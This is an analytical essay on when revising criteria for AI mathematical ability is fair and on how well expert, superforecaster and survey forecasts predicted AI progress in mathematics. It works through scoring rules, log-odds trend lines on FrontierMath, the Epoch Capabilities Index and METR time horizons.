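*Summits and Goalposts* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who asked when scientists may adjust a theory that has run into trouble. Astronomers faced a similar question long before AI skeptics did. Those who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding circles to explain motions they had already observed, and these additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers also adjusted their picture, by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. This adjustment was justified because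 it made a prediction that could have failed. They calculated where the planet had to be, and Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

Applied to criteria for mathematical ability, the idea gives a rule with three conditions. A revision is fair if

1. there is a reason for it that would have been just as good had the machine failed;
2. the person who makes it would apply the new criterion to people as well; and
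3. the person states the new criterion before the next result, clearly enough for that result to meet it.

The condition about people is needed because it is easy to hold machines to a standard that nobody would apply elsewhere. A common response to the unit distance disproof was that the model had only applied known methods with great patience. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* agrees with that description, but adds that a graduate student who had done the same "would now be a celebrity". A skeptic may still find patience less impressive than a new idea, as long as they judge the student the same way. The condition needs some care with value judgments, because a person may sincerely want human beings in particular to understand mathematics. That wish is about what mathematics is for, so it can't serve as a test of what machines can do.

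*Summits and Goalposts* offers the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of stating a criterion in advance. François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills, and built a test on that idea. Models approached or passed the human level on each of the first two versions. Chollet and his colleagues released a third in March 2026, and leading models scored below 1% on it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The designers had therefore made a test that models could pass. The two scores also show that a criterion stated in advance should specify the setup, since someone who had said only "a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3" could now argue that it had been met or that it had not.

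If designers build each new test in such a series around what current models find hard, current models will always do badly on the newest test. The low scores are then partly a result of how the designers chose the puzzles, and are weak evidence of how far AI is from human ability overall. The same applies to the fourth tier of FrontierMath, whose organisers paid for problems that o4-mini could not solve.

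### One revision that passes and one that fails

Petrov and colleagues' decision to require complete proofs meets all three conditions. They made this change in early 2025, when models were scoring very well on contests that ask for a final answer, but their reason, that a right answer can rest on a bad argument, did not depend on those scores. Human contestants at the USA Mathematical Olympiad have always had to write proofs, so the same standard already applied to people. Petrov and colleagues also published their marking scheme and results in March 2025, well before any model scored highly on the proofs, and the contest supplies new problems every year.

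The criterion also worked as a fair one should, since researchers from the same group reported the near-perfect score when a model met it a year later. But their 2025 conclusion did not last. A critic can have excellent reasons for changing a criterion and still be badly wrong about how long machines will take to meet the new one.

Newport's comments on the unit distance result include an unjustified change of criterion, at least if the new criterion is read as a test of ability. He remarked that few markets are smaller or less lucrative than academic mathematics. If the model were brilliant "in some more general way", he argued, OpenAI would obviously have shown it solving problems that earn or save its customers a lot of money.

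Newport's revenue criterion has some independent justification, because skill at mathematics may not carry over to other work, but revenue is a strange way to measure that. The criterion fails partly because nobody applies it to people. Erdős spent his life on problems with no market, and no one concludes that he lacked general intelligence. It also fails because Newport did not commit in advance to a sum, a type of task or a date, so an enthusiast could not say which later result would satisfy him.

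This does not prove that Newport moved the goalposts, which would require showing that the result met a criterion he had set earlier. He was writing partly about OpenAI's business, where revenue is the right measure, and he called AI's role in mathematics "genuinely important and exciting". He could easily turn his underlying worry into a fair criterion by naming several kinds of work outside mathematics and coding, recording how well skilled people do them, and saying in advance what score from a model would change his mind.

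## How accurate were forecasts of AI in mathematics?

Nobody can score Litt's "obviously not", because he attached no date or probability to it. Other people made numerical forecasts, which several organisations have collected since 2021. Most forecasts about mathematics were too slow, a few by decades. Some groups came close, and some forecasts about AI in general were too fast.

### The MATH contest

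In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had built the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would have reached on it by 30 June of each of the next four years. Forecasters competed for prize money on the platform Hypermind. The record at the time was 6.9%. Their central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. The best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the forecasters had considered so high a score very unlikely.

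Unlucky timing made the miss look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published it on the day the forecast fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecast of 52% for 2025 was too low in any case, since the best score that met the contest's rules was already 69.6% in June 2023.

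Forecasters did much better in the second year. Steinhardt published a forecast in July 2022, when he already knew about Minerva, and the 2023 score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his median. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Steinhardt also predicted where the gains would come from and was mostly right, though he forgot that later models would be trained on more data as well as being bigger.

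After the first year, Steinhardt believed that AI experts were even worse at forecasting than the Hypermind crowd, but he later noted that he had based this on informal hallway conversations. Experts who had to give formal probabilities, with a little money at stake, did fairly well in 2023. Many of the dismissals that enthusiasts now quote were also casual remarks, so they may be a poor guide to what the same people would have predicted in a contest.

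### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise between June and October 2022. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known.

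In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts on two questions about mathematics. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% probability to the result that models achieved on the MATH benchmark, and experts had given it 21.4%. For an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

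The superforecasters' early forecasts on MATH were especially low. In the first round they put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. Steinhardt attributes the low forecasts to their failure to predict Minerva, which he takes as a sign of miscalibrated intuitions, though he says some may have run out of time. Their forecasts were much higher in the final round, when the AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%.

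A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. Under the squared-error rule, often called the Brier score, the penalty for a forecast of probability p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The table applies both rules to the olympiad forecasts and adds a 50% forecast for comparison.

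| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty | Squared error had there been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 | 0.0074 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.2500 |

Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For squared error, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and reports q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is smallest when q = p.

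The two scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong. Squared error cannot exceed 1, so the two groups' scores differ by only 0.12. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and the groups' scores differ by 1.32, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio 8.6/2.3 (about 3.7). The medal was therefore evidence for the experts' judgment over the superforecasters' by a factor of 3.7, although a forecast of 50% would have scored better than either group's.

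One surprise does not prove that the superforecasters judged badly, since about one in 43 events given a well-calibrated 2.3% chance will still happen. But they also underestimated progress on MATH and two other language-model benchmarks. Across the four questions, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The four surprises were not independent, because they all resulted from better language models.

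The tournament also compared people's forecasts with two simple algorithms, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either algorithm across the resolved questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the group beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

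We can infer little about mathematics from this result. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, including some of those on weapons, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions but would have been badly wrong for MATH or the olympiad. The participants also did not underestimate every technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air in 2024 was 32 times too high, and experts' was 60 times too high.

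### What AI researchers expected

The largest errors come from surveys of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Among other questions, the group asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The median respondent gave all but four of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

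Two of the four exceptions were in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives 22 years for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years, the longest forecast for any of the 39 tasks, for solving a long-standing problem "such as a Millennium Prize problem". Respondents thought a robot would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years before AI could solve such a problem. This is the misjudgment Moravec had warned about, since people find wiring a house much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

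Counting from 2023, those waits would end in 2045 and 2050. The unit distance result of May 2026 plausibly fit the first description, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed that September.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, and the median forecast became less accurate. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

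AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods, with good reason. The invitation was vague about the topic, AI Impacts paid people to respond, and few of those who started dropped out. But the *FAQ* also says that the forecasts should be treated as rough estimates, and that answers are sensitive to framing choices that look unimportant. The survey took about 15 minutes, and most questions went to a random fraction of the respondents. Even a careful survey can only establish what researchers believe, and most people who train neural networks have no special knowledge of what makes a theorem hard to prove.

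A median forecast is the year by which a respondent thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so somebody who names 2054 may still see a real chance of it happening by 2027. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median of the 17 forecasters was December 2035, but together they gave more than a one-in-four chance to a date before 2030.

### Two sets of forecasts for FrontierMath

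In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel known as LEAP. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their reasoning in writing. The panel also includes superforecasters, and members of the public answer the same questions.

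In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, participants forecast the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The record they saw was 19%, which Epoch AI had measured for o4-mini.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes an earlier survey, with 421 respondents, that collected forecasts of scores on the same benchmark for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. Before it closed, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%.

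| Group | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, winter 2024–25 | 40% | Not asked | Not asked |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public, summer 2025 | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Best actual score | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 | |

The AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right, although they answered about six months before the LEAP experts and had far less impressive credentials. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people interested in AI risk, recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

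Survey respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't support the idea that believing in fast progress makes people better forecasters. The group's forecasts were also 7 points too high on a coding benchmark and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark. A simpler explanation for the mathematics forecasts is that many respondents had just seen o3 multiply the record by twelve.

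The LEAP experts were roughly right about 2025. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%, so the actual score of 40.7% was high but unsurprising. Their longer-term forecasts were much less accurate. Only 23% of the experts expected models to reach 90% by the end of 2030, but Todd reports a score of 94%, more than four years before then.

In their written reasons, some panelists expected rapid gains because mathematics is easy to check, which helps in training. Others thought the fastest progress was already over. One mathematician on the panel wrote, "I am deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", arguing that such models replicate linguistic patterns and that advanced mathematics takes conceptual creativity. This comes close to a claim of impossibility, and it was written in the same summer that language models won olympiad gold. The panel's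 answers are anonymous, so nobody can check what the mathematician says now.

The 94% may not settle the question, however. Murphy and colleagues wrote that if Epoch AI changed the problems, they would try to have models tested on the April 2025 version. Epoch AI has since corrected or removed 43% of those problems. A model that solves a problem correctly would lose the point if the old answer key was wrong, so even a perfect mathematician might not score 90% on the original set. A forecast of 75% could turn out to be right because of mistakes in the test.

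### The small print of a Millennium Prize

LEAP's second survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, just after the olympiad results. Participants estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

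Those with low forecasts often argued that the problems needed new concepts and that the current kind of AI could not produce them. Many pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of them. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof fifteen months after that remark.

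But the panel's question resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that an AI, or people who testify to substantial help from one, found a solution. If people found it with an AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The only prize so far was awarded more than seven years after Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture.

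Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He put the chance at 2% for the end of 2027, because he reasoned that a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025 to be recognised in time. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median, and 80% for 2040. His first number alone would suggest that he was one of the panel's strongest skeptics about AI, but he was one of its more optimistic members.

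Mayland's reading may not be the only one, because the criteria mention credible reports that a solution has been found and do not explicitly require a prize or formal recognition. If the Forecasting Research Institute counts the Clay Mathematics Institute's announcement that Navier–Stokes had "apparently been settled" as a credible report, the 2027 question could resolve "yes". If it waits for the formal procedure, the proof cannot qualify before late 2028, and the question will resolve "no" even though AI produced the proof more than a year before the deadline.

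The scores depend heavily on which reading is used. If the question resolves "no", the experts' 10% has a squared error of 0.01 and Mayland's 2% has one of 0.0004, so both forecasts look excellent. If it resolves "yes", the errors are 0.81 and 0.96, and Mayland scores worse than the panel even though he expected more from AI than most of its members did. The forecasts for 2030 are better evidence of what people thought AI could do, because they allowed until the end of 2028 for a solution to appear in print. The experts' 20% was far too cautious under either reading.

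Rules also affected the Metaculus question with the median of 2035, which required an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's staff steered the Navier–Stokes search, so a strict judge could reject the proof even after a journal publishes it. The MATH contest also banned calculators, which excluded the 84.3% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 by running code.

Some low forecasts were right. On another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a median probability of 1% to a solution before July 2025, and none appeared. A forecast that something won't happen in the next few months stays correct until a few months before it happens, which is one reason a good record on short deadlines is weak evidence about longer ones.

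### Who came closer?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-timed forecast of a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem. In January 2025 he said that the company, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" one of the problems and would do so within "a year or year and a half". Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The proof arrived in September 2026, about two months after his deadline, but it came from OpenAI rather than DeepMind.

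LEAP's participants had access to this statement. Many of those with high forecasts treated it as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecasts. He said he had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person" and how far to trust him. Hassabis had private knowledge of his company's research but also a commercial reason to sound confident, and outsiders could not easily tell how much each had influenced his statement.

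Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted this year's progress on open problems. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd does not quote Schmidt, so it is unclear how specific the forecast was or how closely events matched it. But if Todd describes it fairly, progress made Marcus's dismissal obsolete in little more than a year, though a wrong prediction is not evidence that he moved the goalposts.

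Picking out Hassabis and Schmidt afterwards makes company insiders look like better forecasters than they were. Executives make many predictions, and in late 2026 people tend to remember the ones that came true.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about three years. In February 2026, two of its writers compared its numbers with what had happened (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They calculated a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65, so a year of events in the scenario had taken about 18 months. By July 2026, further data had raised the pace to about 0.75, or 16 months.

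These percentages depend partly on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories, the mean was already 75% in February and the median 84%, though they considered this a worse measure. They were also evaluating their own work. The results they discuss are mainly about coding, company finances and computing power, so the scenario's overestimate of progress is not evidence that anyone expected too much of AI in mathematics. Slow progress on one coding benchmark surprised them. They had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

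### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, published his review of 18 months of forecasts on 24 October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thinks that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, someone who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

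Todd also assessed his own forecast. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. He also blames a mistake about how benchmark scores rise, which made early gains look smaller than they were. Like Litt, who said in February 2026 that he expected to lose his bet with Besiroglu, Todd admits the error without redefining the question.

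Todd probably overstates one of his misses. He says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models had already reached 94% by September. But LEAP's questions covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and 32% is almost exactly the experts' median for 2025. If his forecast was for 2025, it was about 8 points too low instead of more than 60.

His conclusion also depends on which forecasts he chose. He made most of the forecasts he scores in detail himself, on LEAP, about benchmarks, the use of AI at work and company revenue, and he adds the researcher survey and *AI 2027*. One of the forecasts is about the time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed between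 20 April and 11 May expected the horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different picture because it tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By early September, only one of the five it had settled had come true. The four failures include forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a site that looks for loud claims will tend to find exaggerated ones. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

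The two lists nevertheless agree about mathematics. The ledger's only successful prediction is an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and Todd gives mathematics its own section and writes in the heading that almost no one predicted the progress there.

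## How well does extending past trends work?

Todd traces his low forecasts for FrontierMath to two mistakes about trends. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He also could not tell, in early 2025, whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued.

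Trend extrapolation means extending the past course of a measured quantity into the future. It is crude, but individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament failed to beat an algorithm that only extrapolated trends. People who forecast AI this way have mostly extended the scores on a single benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks that models can complete.

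### Two lines through FrontierMath

The simplest method is to draw a straight line through one benchmark's scores. On the problems that became FrontierMath's first three tiers, the best score rose from about 2% on 8 November 2024 to about 40% in December 2025. That is a gain of 38 points in 13¼ months, counting to mid-December, or 2.9 points a month. Nine more months at this rate would add 26 points, for a predicted score of 66% in mid-September 2026. Todd reports 94% for that month.

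The second method uses odds instead of percentages. A model that solves a share p of the problems has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds.

- In November 2024 the log-odds were ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89.
- In December 2025 they were ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41.
- The rise was 3.49 in 13¼ months, or 0.263 a month.
- Nine more months bring the log-odds to −0.41 + 9 × 0.263 = 1.96.
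- Converted back, p = 1/(1 + e^(−1.96)), which is 88%.

A constant rise in log-odds means the odds grow by the same factor each month, here about 1.3. In one month, that raises a score of 2% by only 0.6 percentage points, a score of 40% by more than 6 points, and a score of 94% by 1.3 points.

This S-shaped path suits most benchmarks because their problems differ in difficulty. A steadily improving model first solves a few easy problems, then quickly solves many of medium difficulty, and finally solves the few hardest. A straight line through the percentages ignores this and would pass 100% in September 2027. Even the log-odds line was too slow, reaching 94% in mid-December 2026, three months late. The straight line reaches 94% in July 2027.

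This one success does not show that log-odds lines are reliable. Any two points lie on a line, so the example does not test whether a line is the right shape. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored 19%. A log-odds line from there to December's 40% gives only 68% for September 2026, hardly better than the 64% from a straight line. Most of the rise in log-odds between November 2024 and December 2025 came in the first few months, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. The line from November 2024 did well because it included that jump. A log-odds line through only the November score and o3's would have predicted 94% before the summer of 2025.

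The scores are also uncertain. Log-odds change quickly near zero, so small differences in low scores can affect the forecast. If the first score had been 1% instead of 2%, a difference of about three problems, the forecast would have been 92% instead of 88%. Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of these problems in June 2026, between the second score and the third. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore come from better answer keys, which could not have been predicted by extending a line through the earlier scores.

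### A common scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can compare only models within a limited range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much the better model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks of very different levels on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

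score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's problems are closer in difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4 (both invented). A model with a capability of 2 scores σ(−2), or 12%. If the best models gain 0.55 a year, the best model will score 55% next year and 92% the year after. The log-odds of a score are α(C − D), so if capability rises in a straight line, the log-odds on every benchmark do too. The common scale therefore extends the log-odds method by using one capability trend for all the benchmarks.

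Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs scores on both the easiest and the hardest benchmark, because models with scores on benchmarks of neighbouring difficulty connect the two. Only differences on the scale have meaning, since adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

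The capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by about 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The formula contains no dates, so it does not force this steady rise.

Ho and colleagues then tested how well a forecaster would have done by extending the trend from the start of September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as about the worst for this method. The forecast would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They think the likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first one that month, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

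The size of the error depends on which slope the forecaster had used. When Ho and colleagues later allowed the slope to change over time, they found a rate of 0.352 a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it. The best model in June 2024 scored 1.81. Extending the slower rate from there would have predicted a score of about 2.2 by August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 2.65 when it came out that month, so the forecast would have captured less than half of the improvement.

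Epoch AI keeps an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The updated scores allow another test. A straight line from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 to GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, extended to 9 June 2026, gives 162.4. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The close match is partly luck, because Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way and Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results come in.

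The trend of 8 points a year that Epoch AI measured before April 2024 would have given a very different answer. Extending it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 gives about 146 two years later. The same method on the same scale worked very well from 2025 to 2026 but badly from 2024 to 2026, because reasoning models arrived at the start of the longer period. Nothing of comparable importance interrupted the trend between 2025 and 2026.

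### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long each takes a skilled person. They have a model attempt them all, then fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. If a model completes nearly all five-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour tasks, its horizon is one hour. That hour is the time a person would need, and the model itself may take a few minutes.

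The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. Forecasters plot it on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. The METR researcher Becker called the trend surprisingly steady in a talk summarised by AI Engineer.

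The trend has been steady enough to extend, but it has sped up. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months. Extending GPT-5's 3 hours by six months gives 5.4 hours at the original rate and 9.8 hours at the faster one. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is only one model, and individual results scatter widely around any trend line. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which was only two months older.

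The post warns that the faster doubling could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose, which all involve coding, a skill AI companies work especially hard to improve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had based forecasts of automated programming on the time horizon, but their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) identifies two "huge weaknesses" in this approach. First, nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Second, people disagree about how much the doubling itself should speed up, which can lead to vastly different predictions. They now combine the time horizon with two other measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers.

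The time horizon fits mathematics even less well. Placing a task on the scale requires knowing how long a skilled person takes to complete it, which nobody knows for problems that are still open.

One can still try to extend METR's software trend to mathematics, using Litt's July 2025 comparison between olympiad problems, at an hour and a half each, and months of research. Suppose a research result takes six months, or about 1,000 working hours. Going from an hour and a half to 1,000 hours requires 9.4 doublings, which take five and a half years at METR's original rate and a little under three years at the faster one. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture ten months after the olympiad. Either a time horizon measured in mathematics would have grown much faster than the one measured in software, or the time people need is a poor guide to which theorems are hard for machines.

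### Has progress sped up?

Several analyses found that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise 90% faster in April of that year, and that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October. Ho and colleagues found nearly the same speed-up on their version of the index, but when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Their result on the real data is therefore weak evidence unless other measures support it.

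Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early data for each of four measures of capability. They recorded each curve's prediction errors on the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. One of the four measures was a mathematics index combining results on individual questions from several contests, FrontierMath and the hardest level of MATH.

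Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, including mathematics. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted the data on those three best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the researchers could not say exactly how fast progress was growing. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best, though the researchers had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

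These results support extending the recent trend, but a forecaster could not have used the pair of lines that did best before September 2024, because the kind of model the second line describes was not yet public. Epoch AI also notes that three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work at the company, estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval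 of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

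METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI progress is partly speeding up further progress, and a straight-line forecast will tend to underestimate it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They had built a forecasting model to represent this feedback. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in even the model's most aggressive version. If METR is right, including acceleration in the forecast was not enough to get the timing right.

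### What drives the gains

A trend is safer to extend if one knows what produces it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his essay. He was disputing the common assumption that capability depends mainly on the computing used to train a model, which would let forecasters predict progress from companies' chip purchases. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, for producing training data and for reinforcement learning.

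Anthropic has a stake in this argument. Since June it has been asking lawmakers to lower the amount of training computation at which safety rules apply, and Kaplan's figures support that request. But an outside estimate also supports Kaplan's account. Ho and colleagues compared models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing, to separate the effect of computing from that of better methods. They concluded that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Even with computing held fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 a year, more than half of the total trend of 0.55. However, their estimates of the yearly saving range from none to a factor of 50, so this support is not very strong.

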